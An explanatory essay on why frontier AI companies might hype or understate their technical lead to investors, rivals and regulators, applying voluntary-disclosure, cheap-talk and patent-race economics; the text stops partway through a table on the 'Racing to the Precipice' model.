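# Fundraising hype and strategic understatement at frontier AI companies

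## What do AI companies gain by looking advanced, and what by looking behind?

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the most capable level yet reached. In December 2026 these companies include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). xAI, Meta and Microsoft also train large models. All of them need vast numbers of specialised chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid for theirs largely with investors' money, and investors want some idea of how good the technology is before they invest tens of billions of dollars.

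Much of what they want to know depends on the company's lead, meaning how far its best technology, released or not, is ahead of its rivals'. People in the industry usually measure a lead in months. A company with a long lead has reason to advertise it, but also reason to keep quiet, because rivals read the same announcements. A rival that learns how far behind it is, and what put the other company in front, can copy the approach, hire the people who devised it or raise more money. Economists call the leading company's resulting loss a proprietary cost.

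These incentives help identify which statements to check more closely, but they don't show that any particular statement is false. A company may claim to be ahead because it is, or say little because it has little to report. The incentives also differ a good deal between audiences.

### Who is listening

Investors who believe a company is ahead pay more for each share, so the company can raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March 2026 funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO*. The new investors therefore got about 14% of the company. At half that valuation, the same $122 billion would have bought them about 29%.

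Rank probably matters less to investors than this suggests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June 2026, put Anthropic in "pole position", but credited its early focus on business customers more than any technical edge. Axios also expected most big institutions to buy into all the large AI companies, which would leave momentum with little effect. Events in the autumn fit that view. OpenAI cut the target for its next round by $10 billion as some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off of AI stocks, reports Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. Anthropic was affected too, despite its supposed lead. By late October some investors were discussing a value of $1.5 to $1.7 trillion for it, down from $2 trillion earlier, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

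Looking advanced helps a company recruit. Researchers like to work with the strongest models and the most chips, and since these companies pay their staff partly in shares, a reputation for being ahead makes a job offer worth more. But a lead can drive people away. Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly in developing ever more capable systems.

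Customers are harder to impress because they buy what they can use today. A company's lead in unreleased models does little for them, and news that a much better model is coming may persuade some to delay signing a contract. Axios found some businesses already reconsidering their AI bills and looking at cheaper models. For them, the second-best model at a third of the price may be the better buy.

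Governments want the leading AI companies to be based in their countries and on their side, so a company that looks far ahead can hope for contracts and for help with land and electricity. Looking far ahead also makes a company a target for politicians. On the day Anthropic announced that it had begun going public, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres.

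Regulators are one of the two audiences that give a company a real reason to look behind. In June 2026 Washington was waiting for a presidential order that, according to Axios, could require companies to share new models with the government before release. Under such a rule, announcing a major advance would invite more scrutiny than announcing a modest update. But regulation can also give a company a reason to look advanced. A company that wants rules for the whole industry needs people to believe that its technology is powerful enough to need them, and a warning carries more weight when it comes from a leading company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested that a pact to do so might be close. Such proposals, known as pacing, would make understatement more serious,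 because companies can hardly agree to slow down together if one of them is hiding how far it has got.

Rivals are the audience with the most to gain from accurate information. They respond to a visible success by building their own version of it. After Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code took off, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all followed with competing products, as Parekh recounts. Rivals also respond with money. Axios wrote that Anthropic's lead might be fleeting, partly because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. But Google had plenty of reasons to build, and nobody outside the company knows how much smaller its plans would have been if Anthropic had drawn less attention to its progress.

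### Hype, disclosure, withholding and understatement

People often call any bold statement "hype" and any silence "secrecy", but each word then covers very different kinds of conduct. To see the differences, suppose a company's best released model completes 40 out of 100 hard programming tasks, and an internal model, which the company uses but has not released, completes 60.

- Hype makes the technology look more advanced than the evidence supports. The company tells investors that its new model can replace a software engineer, when all it has is a score of 60 on one test.
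- Accurate disclosure would be to publish the 60, say how the company ran the test and admit that the model still fails four tasks in ten.
- Withholding is silence. The company publishes the 40 for the released model and does not mention the other one.
- Understatement takes an actual statement. An interviewer asks the chief executive whether the company has anything much better in-house, and the answer is "not really".

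Withholding and understatement can leave a listener with the same false belief, but withholding is easier to defend. Every company keeps some things to itself, and a listener who knows that can allow for it, but not for a denial they have no reason to doubt. A small change in wording can turn withholding into understatement, as when the company publishes the 40 under the heading "our best results".

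Real statements are often harder to sort. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* reported that, on the day OpenAI announced it had confidentially filed to sell shares, Altman published an expansive vision of the economy after artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). Such a forecast makes no checkable claim about any model OpenAI has built, so it is not clearly hype in the sense used here, but it could still influence potential investors in much the same way.

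A company can also do several of these things at once for different parts of its business. It might exaggerate what its next product will do while keeping quiet about the training method behind it.

### Where a lead can lie

How much a company can hide depends on what its lead consists of.

A lead in released models is the hardest kind to conceal, because anyone with an account can test them. Competitors can run the same benchmarks within hours of a launch, so a company that understated its model's abilities would fool few people for long.

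Internal models are visible mainly to employees and to the partners and testers a company chooses. That group may be growing, as Ma reports that Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They could tell whether the company's public statements match its internal models, although how much they could disclose would depend on the terms they work under.

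Methods are the ways of choosing data, designing a model and training it that let one company get more out of its chips than another. They are known mainly to the people who worked them out. Outsiders cannot see them directly by using the finished model, but employees who change jobs can take them to another company without anyone publishing them. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, for example, had earlier worked at OpenAI, though nothing suggests that this person passed on any secrets.

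Computing power is hard to hide, because a company has to buy or rent it from somebody. Suppliers know what they have sold, and lenders want to see what they are paying for. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that while Anthropic's draft filing was still confidential, the public learned of the company's reported $1.25 billion-a-month contract with xAI from the filing of xAI's owner, SpaceX. Augment also lists a reported chip lease of about $36 billion, which arrangers were then dividing among several lenders.

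Some of these suppliers are competitors. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and trains the Grok models through xAI. Google also trains competing models and supplies Anthropic on a larger scale, with commitments of about $115 billion to its cloud business by Parekh's count. These two rivals therefore know a good part of Anthropic's computing budget, whatever it publishes. They do not know what it does with the chips, so a lead in methods or internal models is easier to protect than a lead in hardware.

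### Why the conflict is sharp now

The sums companies can raise have grown sharply. Before 2026, the largest initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, was the oil company Saudi Aramco's, which raised $25.6 billion in 2019. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion that November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Private money had come in even faster. Parekh finds in Anthropic's accounts that financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, out of the $141.1 billion the company had raised in total by then.

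These companies will also need to raise more money. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects to burn $85 billion in 2028 even if its sales double that year. A company that raises money every few months, rather than once, has to keep showing progress, and each demonstration gives competitors something to study.

The second change is that the leading companies now have models stronger than the ones they sell. Some gap is inevitable because companies test their models before releasing them. Safety concerns could widen it. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability so that safety work could catch up. A pause between training and release would leave the public with older technology for longer. A wider gap makes it harder to judge a company's lead from its products.

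AI companies use their own models to do part of their AI research. The resulting speed-up, called research acceleration, can widen a company's lead without outsiders noticing. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival, and its internal model lets its researchers do 18 months' work in a year while the rival continues at the old pace. After that year, the lead is 12 months. If the rival learns halfway through how the leader is using its model and immediately matches the speed-up, the lead stops growing at nine months. This example is simplified, since real research also has to wait for experiments and chips, but it shows why a company might guard how it uses an internal model more closely than the model's test scores. Investors would very much like to know how the model is used, because a lead that keeps growing is worth far more than one that rivals will soon close.

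### Which companies answer to public shareholders

In the United States, a company listed on a stock exchange must publish regular financial reports and file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. A private company can choose what to disclose and to whom, although the law against defrauding investors also applies to it. The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

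| Company | Its AI models | Status | What outsiders can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude | Listed since November 2026 | Its prospectus, and regular reports from now on |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Grok | Listed since June 2026 | Its prospectus and regular reports |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Gemini | Listed since 2004 | Regular reports |
| Meta | Muse | Listed since 2012 | Regular reports |
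| Microsoft | MAI | Listed since 1986 | Regular reports |
| OpenAI | GPT | Private, with a confidential draft filing at the SEC | What it chooses to publish, and leaks |

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced in a few sentences that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The announcement gave neither a price nor a number of shares. Anthropic filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The shares were sold at $83 and closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

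EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its own listing. In the meantime, it is seeking up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion that it hoped for in September. For now, OpenAI can read all 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, while Anthropic cannot read OpenAI's draft. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's margins in mind.

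Being listed exposes some companies' AI work more than others'. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX all have large businesses besides their models, such as advertising and rocket launches, so a research advance that would transform Anthropic's prospects might barely affect their accounts. A listed company's duty to disclose a fact depends on how important that fact is to its own shareholders, so larger and more diversified companies can probably disclose less about their AI.

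## What happens when investors and rivals hear the same message?

Since about 1980, economists have studied versions of the question of how much a company will tell investors if the law forbids it to lie but doesn't require it to disclose anything. Their answers depend heavily on who else is listening. Nearly every company ends up disclosing when investors are the only audience, but if rivals are listening too, the companies with the longest leads may do best by keeping quiet. Investors then can't tell them from companies with nothing to report.

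To illustrate the theory, suppose there are many AI companies, each with a lead worth x, where x is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100. Each company knows its own x and can prove it. Investors know only the range, and they pay what they expect a lead to be worth. Each company wants to maximize its share price minus the cost of disclosure.

### Why silence fails when only investors listen

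If every company kept quiet, investors would pay the average, 50. A company with a lead worth 80 would do better by proving it, and so would every other company above 50. Once those companies have disclosed, the silent ones all lie between 0 and 50 and are worth 25 on average, so a company at 40 now wants to disclose too. The price investors pay for a silent company then drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on towards zero. Investors read silence as bad news, so all but the worst companies disclose, which economists call unraveling.

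*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes the argument using boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Surprisingly, this works even on a monopolist, because it depends on buyers' suspicion rather than on competitors exposing the seller.

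In the same year, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who may hide any data about a product but may not falsify it. The buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. This holds in every equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour) where the buyer would respond sensibly to any report the salesman might make.

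These results depend on strong assumptions. Disclosure must cost nothing, and investors must be certain that the company knows its own x. Companies must also tell the truth when they speak, which *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* attributes to fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers honest. Milgrom acknowledged that he also assumed the buyer can check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

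Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the many facts available. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Announcements of new AI models are often similarly selective. A company that publishes its five best test scores out of 50 need not fool anybody, as long as readers know that there were 50 tests.

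### A cost for every disclosure

Unraveling stops short of full disclosure if disclosing carries a proprietary cost. In Verrecchia's standard 1983 model, every disclosure has the same fixed cost, c, however good or bad the news.

In the example, a company now discloses only if x − c is more than investors pay for a silent company. At some lead T, a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Companies with leads below T stay silent, and their leads average T/2, so investors pay T/2 for a silent company. A company at T gets T − c if it discloses, so it is indifferent when T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

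If disclosure costs 10, companies with leads worth more than 20 disclose, and investors pay 10 for a silent company. If it costs 30, only companies with leads worth more than 60 disclose, and investors pay 30 for a silent one. At a cost of 50 or more, no company discloses, because even one with a lead worth 100 would keep at most 50, and investors pay 50 for a company when all are silent. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* shows that the original version also includes a discount for risk, as investors pay less for a company when they are less sure of its value.

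Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that companies would be better off if they could all commit in advance to never disclosing. Investors pay the right price on average either way, so disclosure only moves money between strong and weak companies, and companies as a group lose what they spend on it. If disclosure costs 30, for example, 40% of companies disclose, and the average company ends up with 38 instead of 50. But a company that has learned its own lead is worth 90 would rather pay the 30 to disclose it.

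A fixed cost of disclosure can therefore explain why many companies say little, but not why the best of them would, because the weakest companies are always the first to stay quiet. According to Smith, critics of Verrecchia's assumption often argue that the cost should depend on what the company reveals. Rivals have little reason to respond to news that a competitor is doing badly.

### Investors who are unsure there is anything to disclose

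Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Proprietary cost can't be the reason, because disclosing these facts has none. In the explanation Smith sets out, investors don't know whether the manager has learned anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but a quarter of the companies in the example don't know what their leads are worth and can't prove that they don't know. Informed companies then disclose leads worth more than 33.3 and keep quiet about those worth less. In a group of 100 companies, the 25 uninformed ones have leads worth 50 on average. Of the 75 informed ones, 25 have leads worth less than 33.3, and these average 16.7. The average across all 50 silent companies is therefore 33.3, which is what a company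 right at the threshold would get by disclosing.

This kind of doubt is realistic for AI. A company can measure its own internal model but not its rivals' unreleased ones, so it may not know how far ahead it is. In Dye's theory, however, the doubt protects only companies with bad news. The threshold always lies below the average of 50, because silent companies are at best a mixture of average and poor ones, and any company that knows it is well ahead would rather disclose. Leaks weaken this protection by showing that the managers did know something. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) describe managers who disclose their information to preempt a leak.

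### Rivals who respond only to a long lead

In Wagenhofer's 1990 theory, a rival hears whatever the company tells investors and can respond in a way that harms the company, for instance by building a competing product. Responding is worthwhile only if the rival believes the company's value is above some threshold. Suijs (1999) restates the theory in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* and works through a case with equally likely values, which is easy to adapt to the AI companies.

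Suppose a company can disclose a lead below 80 without loss, but disclosing a lead above 80 provokes rivals, and their response lowers the company's value by 60. Let x be the value of a company's lead and P the price of a company that stays silent. A company below 80 discloses if x is greater than P. A company above 80 stays silent if x − 60 is less than P. If every company above 80 meets that condition, the silent companies are those from 0 to P and those from 80 to 100.

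P must equal the average lead in this group. The weak part of the group covers a range of length P and averages P/2. The strong part covers a range of length 20 and averages 90. So

P = (P × P/2 + 20 × 90) / (P + 20)

Multiplying out gives P² + 40P − 3,600 = 0, and the positive solution is P = −20 + √4,000, or about 43.2.

A company with a lead worth 100 would keep 40 if it disclosed, less than the 43.2 it gets by staying silent, so even the best company prefers silence. Rivals who see a silent company expect its lead to be worth about 43, far below 80, so they leave it alone.

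Companies with leads between about 43 and 80 therefore disclose, while the weakest and strongest stay silent. Investors price a company worth 79 at 79, but a silent one worth 100 at 43. About 63 in every 100 companies are silent, and 20 of those 63 have leads above 80, so an investor who reads silence as failure will be wrong about nearly a third of silent companies.

Silence works only if both strong and weak companies stay silent. If only the weak ones did, investors would keep lowering their valuation of silent companies until those companies chose to disclose. Rivals, meanwhile, would infer that a silent company was far ahead if only strong companies stayed silent. *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor* (Orhun, 2011) gives a case where hiding fails for this second reason. Every type of company reveals itself except the one whose market looks most attractive to a newcomer,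 so the newcomer can identify that company by its silence.

But in this example, strong companies can hide only if rivals' response costs them at least about 57, which is more than half of what the best possible lead is worth. If the response cost 50 instead of 60, the company worth 100 could keep 50 by disclosing and would leave the silent group. Others near the top would follow, the group's average would fall, and the group would unravel.

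Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, even at a cost of 60. If investors assume that any silent company is worthless, a company with a lead of 80 will disclose and keep the remaining 20. In a third equilibrium, only companies with leads below about 26 or between 80 and about 86 stay silent. The outcome therefore depends partly on what investors expect. Every company does at least as well when the strongest and weakest stay silent as when everyone discloses, so companies have no reason to encourage investors to treat silence as failure.

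Suijs added a fixed cost of disclosure to Wagenhofer's theory, which makes silence more likely. Full disclosure is no longer possible, however small the fixed cost, and complete silence becomes possible. For example, no company discloses in one equilibrium if every disclosure costs 10, rivals respond to leads above some point between 50 and 60, and their response costs the company at least another 40. If rivals instead respond to leads above 30 and the response costs 60, companies with leads between 30 and 50 can end up silent while stronger ones disclose and weaker ones pay 10 to prove that their leads are too small for rivals to respond to.

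Secrecy may also be of little use if rivals will enter the market anyway. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) studies an established company whose profits fall if a newcomer enters its market. In Smith's summary, the company discloses its information when the newcomer is already optimistic about the market or can enter cheaply, because the newcomer will probably enter whatever the company says, so the company may as well please its investors. The company can stay silent when the newcomer is pessimistic or entry is expensive, because the newcomer's decision then depends on what it hears. Entering frontier AI costs tens of billions of dollars, which favours secrecy, but the main rivals are already in the market and spending heavily, so one more announcement may not change their plans much. Evidence is needed to establish how strongly they respond.

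Smith separates good news that also encourages competitors from good news that discourages them. A company would gladly announce an exclusive supply of chips, which is the discouraging kind. Evidence that a new training method works has mixed effects. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* explains that a rival that learns of such an innovation is discouraged by the other company's efficiency but can also copy part of the innovation. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, finds cases where competitors would agree in advance to share information about costs if they compete on output, or about demand if they compete on price. But they may regret the agreement once they know what they have to reveal.

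### Raising money in view of rivals

A company with a new training method could show investors part of it instead of all or nothing. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) develops a theory of this choice. An innovator wants to convince others that it has something valuable, but can do so only in ways that also give competitors directly useful knowledge. Their earlier paper (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980, in *Innovation and Communication*) considers a company that sells new shares to pay for an investment it cannot fully explain to the buyers. It shows that, under a wide range of conditions, there is an equilibrium in which investors can judge the company's knowledge from what it does to convince them.

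Suppose a company's lead is worth 90, and it can convince investors of this by publishing a method that lets rivals catch up by 15. Publishing reduces the lead to 75, but investors will pay that full amount, well above the 43 they would pay if the company kept the method secret. This is uncomfortable for investors, because the more convincing the technical evidence a company publishes, the more of its lead it has probably given away.

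Rivals can also learn from the financing itself. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, assumed that a competitor sees the contract between a company and its investors and adjusts its own plans. They asked whether strong and weak companies would reveal their type by choosing different contracts or pool by choosing the same one. Their main result is that reasonable equilibria maximise the company's expected profit before it pays its investors, averaged over the private information it might have. In a working paper the year before, they reported that often all the reasonable equilibria involve pooling.

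Intuitively, investors break even on average. If strong and weak companies raise money on the same terms, the strong sell their shares too cheaply and the weak sell theirs for too much, and the errors cancel. Only the rivals' response changes the total. In the example with a cost of 60, full disclosure would cost a fifth of the companies 60 each and lower the average from 50 to 38, whereas hiding keeps it at 50. The two theories are built differently, so this is only an analogy, but it favours the equilibrium with silence.

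### Claims that nobody can check

When an executive tells an interviewer that the company is "months ahead," economists call the claim cheap talk. The speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't verify it. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons worked out when people should believe such claims.

Farrell and Gibbons model one speaker and two listeners. The speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each listener chooses between two actions. The speaker gains or loses from each listener's action, and the two effects add up. In private, a listener can believe the speaker only if the speaker does better by being honest with that listener in both situations. In public, the speaker only has to do better by being honest when the effects of both listeners' actions are combined. If telling the truth gains the speaker 5 with one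 listener and loses 3 with the other, the speaker still does better by telling the truth. They prove that a speaker with reason to be honest with each listener in private also has reason to be honest in public, but that the reverse doesn't hold.

An AI company always wants investors to think its lead is long and rivals to think it is short. Neither should believe it in private. Whether both can believe it in public depends on how the temptations differ between strong and weak companies:

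- If convincing investors is worth 50 to every company and provoking rivals costs every company 30, all of them claim a long lead and nobody learns anything.
- If provoking rivals costs every company 70, all of them claim to be behind, which is just as uninformative.
- If a strong company gains 50 from investors and loses 30 to rivals, while a weak one would gain 20 and lose 35, both tell the truth.

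Farrell and Gibbons call the last case mutual discipline. It requires a weak company to fear rivals more than it wants investors' money. That seems doubtful in AI, where a company that has fallen behind may need new money the most.

Farrell and Gibbons also discuss a company that investors would believe in private but a possible competitor would not. If investors matter more to the company, their presence keeps its public statements honest, and the competitor learns something too. If the competitor matters more, its presence ruins the company's credibility with investors. Farrell and Gibbons call this second case subversion.

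A company can also do better by saying nothing than by making a claim that everyone believes. Suppose investors and rivals both think there is an even chance that the company has a long lead. That may be enough for investors to buy shares, because they don't want to miss a winner, but not enough for rivals to change their plans. By staying vague, the company can raise money without provoking its rivals. In Farrell and Gibbons' example, a boss with two candidates for one promotion keeps both by not telling either who will get it.

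### How well do AI companies fit the assumptions?

Unraveling requires claims that investors can check. Grossman contrasted a claim about the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which outsiders can't verify, partly because nobody has defined "best". A company's claims about its lead look more like the doctor's, because even a thorough test of its models doesn't show what rivals have in-house. A company that refuses to put a number on its lead may therefore be unable to prove one, and investors shouldn't conclude that the lead is small.

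Even when a company can prove a fact, investors may disagree about what it means. Dutta and Trueman (2002) studied managers who can credibly disclose facts but not what those facts mean for the company's value, and who therefore can't be sure how investors will interpret them. A score of 60 out of 100 on a hard programming test might impress one investor and disappoint another who had expected 70. The manager has to guess how investors will react before deciding whether to publish the score.

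Grossman suggested that sellers guarantee something buyers can check when buyers can't check quality itself. A car maker can't easily prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to repair any that break down. An AI company could in principle promise investors extra shares if it failed to reach a technical target by a certain date. A company that believed its own forecasts would expect this promise to cost it little.

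Most of the theory also assumes that investors and rivals hear the same thing. In practice, a private company can open a data room, a collection of documents for prospective investors who agree to keep them secret. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, observe that research on disclosure has neglected the choice of whom to tell. In the example with a cost of 60, a company that privately proves a lead worth 90 gets 90 if nothing leaks and 30 if everything does. Unless the chance of a leak is above about 78%, this is better on average than the 43 it would get by hiding the lead.

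Even if a company shows its documents only to investors, the price of the deal can reveal its lead to rivals. If investors who have seen the documents pay a high price, and rivals learn of it, they can work out that the lead is long. The press regularly reports the valuations of big AI companies' funding rounds, as it did with OpenAI's $852 billion in March 2026. Rivals learn less from a valuation than they would from the documents, because it also reflects sales, chips and the mood of the market. Still, a company that wants its share price to fully reflect a hidden lead risks revealing that lead. Big institutions also often invest in several AI companies at once, so the people reading one company's secrets may own part of its rival. And once a company sells shares to the general public, it can't show the documents privately to every buyer.

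The basic theory assumes that managers care only about today's share price. Smith lists reasons why they might not, including lawsuits and the value of a reputation for being forthcoming. According to *No news is good news*, when investors expect a company to disclose bad news for fear of being sued, they treat silence as a good sign. A company with a hidden lead would then lose less by keeping quiet.

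Owners who plan to keep their shares have a more direct reason for silence. Disclosure reduces their lead, while a higher share price today helps them only with the shares they sell. With the fixed cost of 10, a company that gives equal weight to today's price and the eventual value of its lead gets half the benefit of disclosing but bears the whole cost, so the threshold for disclosure rises from 20 to 40.

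The effect is larger for a company that sells only a small stake. Suppose a company's lead is worth 90, it needs to raise 12, and its present owners will keep the rest. If investors know the truth, the owners sell about 13% of the company. If the company hides its lead and investors value it at 43, the owners have to sell about 28%. The extra stake is worth about 13, so the owners should keep quiet whenever rivals' response to disclosure would cost them more than that. Owners who cared only about today's price would disclose unless the response cost at least 47. But the case for silence weakens as the company raises more. If it needs 36, hiding costs the owners about 39, and rivals would have to do three times as much damage before silence was worth it.

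## Would looking less advanced slow rivals down?

Hiding a lead makes sense only if rivals would speed up on discovering it. Theories in which the strongest companies keep quiet assume they would. But rivals who learn they are far behind may decide that they can't win and spend their money on something else, in which case the leader should advertise its lead. Discussions of AI tend to blur these possibilities. People often say that a release is bad for "race dynamics", and *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* criticizes that phrase for conflating several mechanisms.

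### What a rival learns from an announcement

When a company announces an advance, rivals learn that it is possible, which makes them more eager to try. They also learn something about how far ahead the company is, which may discourage them.

Suppose entering a race costs a follower 4 and the winner gets 20. The follower thinks there is a 30% chance that the technology can work, and a 50% chance of winning if it does. It expects 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3, so it stays out. Then the leader shows that the technology works. If the follower sees that it is only slightly behind, it might put its chance of winning at 40%, expect 8, and enter. If it sees that it is far behind, it might put its chance at 10%, expect 2, and stay out.

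The worst announcement for a company with a long lead is one that proves the technology works but leaves the size of the lead unclear. If the follower thinks a small lead and a large one are equally likely, it has a 25% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 5, so it enters. It stays out only if it thinks the chance of a large lead is above two thirds. So once rivals know the technology works, a company far ahead does better to prove its lead than to play it down. Understatement helps it only while rivals still doubt that the technology is possible, and then it has to hide the achievement itself.

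Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, call the two reactions the encouragement effect and the competition effect. They study a contest between two competitors who don't know at the start whether the first of its two stages can be completed. News of one competitor's progress encourages the other if it doubted that the goal was feasible, and discourages it if it already knew. Hearing no news can also make a competitor quit. One who knows the goal is feasible grows more pessimistic over time, assuming that the other must have made progress by now. One who isn't sure, and is making no progress, starts to suspect that the goal isn't feasible. This favours withholding news of progress, provided that rivals have no other source for it.

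A lead can also reveal how much the leader thinks the prize is worth. *Fighting for Lemons* shows that evidence of a valuable prize can offset the discouragement of falling behind. In the example, a follower with a 10% chance of winning would enter after all if the leader's effort persuaded it that the prize was worth 50 instead of 20.

Deterrence is weaker still if the runner-up also wins something. Suppose second prize is 2.5, an eighth of the winner's. A follower with a 10% chance of winning then expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 4.25, so it enters. Frontier AI looks more like this than like a race with one prize, since several companies earn a lot from models that aren't the best available.

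### When followers give up

Economists who study patent races have found conditions under which even a tiny visible lead is enough to make a rival drop out. In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a company becomes more likely to make a discovery the longer it has worked on it, and it can't speed up its work. A company racing alone would expect a profit, but two competing companies would both expect to lose money. If both kept going, the company that started first would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit despite the competition. It would never quit after that, so the follower would have to. The follower foresees this and drops out at once, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

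The result holds only if the follower can't overtake the leader. In the second model, the companies have to make a preliminary invention first, and a follower who gets lucky with it can jump ahead. That chance can be enough to keep the follower in the race.

In the third, each company learns of the other's progress only after a delay. In each period it can take one step, or sprint and take two at more than twice the cost. A follower two or more steps behind quits, while companies that are level sprint if the finish is close enough. A follower one step behind may gamble. Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two cost 4. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, and if both finish in the same period, the one with more total steps wins. The follower quits 70% of the time and otherwise sprints, hoping the leader will take only one step, which it does 40% of the time.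 They tie in 12% of races, and the follower wins half of those.

If the delay is halved, the follower has to be twice as close to keep competing, and with no delay any lead is enough to make it stop. But the leader benefits here from seeing the follower catching up. The model is little help in understanding a leader that hides its own position, because each company always learns where the other stood at the end of the previous period.

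*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added technological uncertainty and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that both companies step up their research if the follower catches up. On this logic, a company that makes a long lead look short makes its rivals work harder.

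The limited evidence from real people is consistent with this. In the laboratory patent races in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), players put in the most effort on average when they were tied. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) fits a model to 57 data-science competitions on the website Kaggle, where a public leaderboard shows scores as they come in. In the model, a higher top score makes players less likely to submit another entry, because they have less chance of beating it. But the average prize was about $30,000, and a player loses little by giving up on a Kaggle contest.

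The main AI companies would lose much more by giving up, given what they have already spent, and a better training method could let any of them overtake. Google and Meta also have existing businesses to defend. A visible lead therefore seems more likely to deter newcomers or their investors than companies already at the frontier. Still, deterrence is a recognised motive for publishing. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists signalling strength and inducing risk-averse competitors to leave among the reasons for disclosure in patent races.

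Rivals can also respond by changing what they work on. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, consider companies that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose development takes four years on average with the old technology and one year with the new. If finding the new technology takes between about 1.5 and 2.4 years on average, both companies start by looking for it. If one company sees that the other has found it, it abandons its own research and rushes out a product with the old technology, hoping to finish first. Keeping the breakthrough secret prevents this rush to market, though it may not slow the rival's research. Kim and Poggi also find that companies conceal breakthroughs when the prize is very large and the law protects those who were already using a discovery in secret.

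### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A rival can also catch up by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone equally. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

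If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its capability gap over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe, because the second team would gain too little from reducing safety to try it.

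If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. A dangerous outcome then requires every team to be weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful one wins. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows everyone's |
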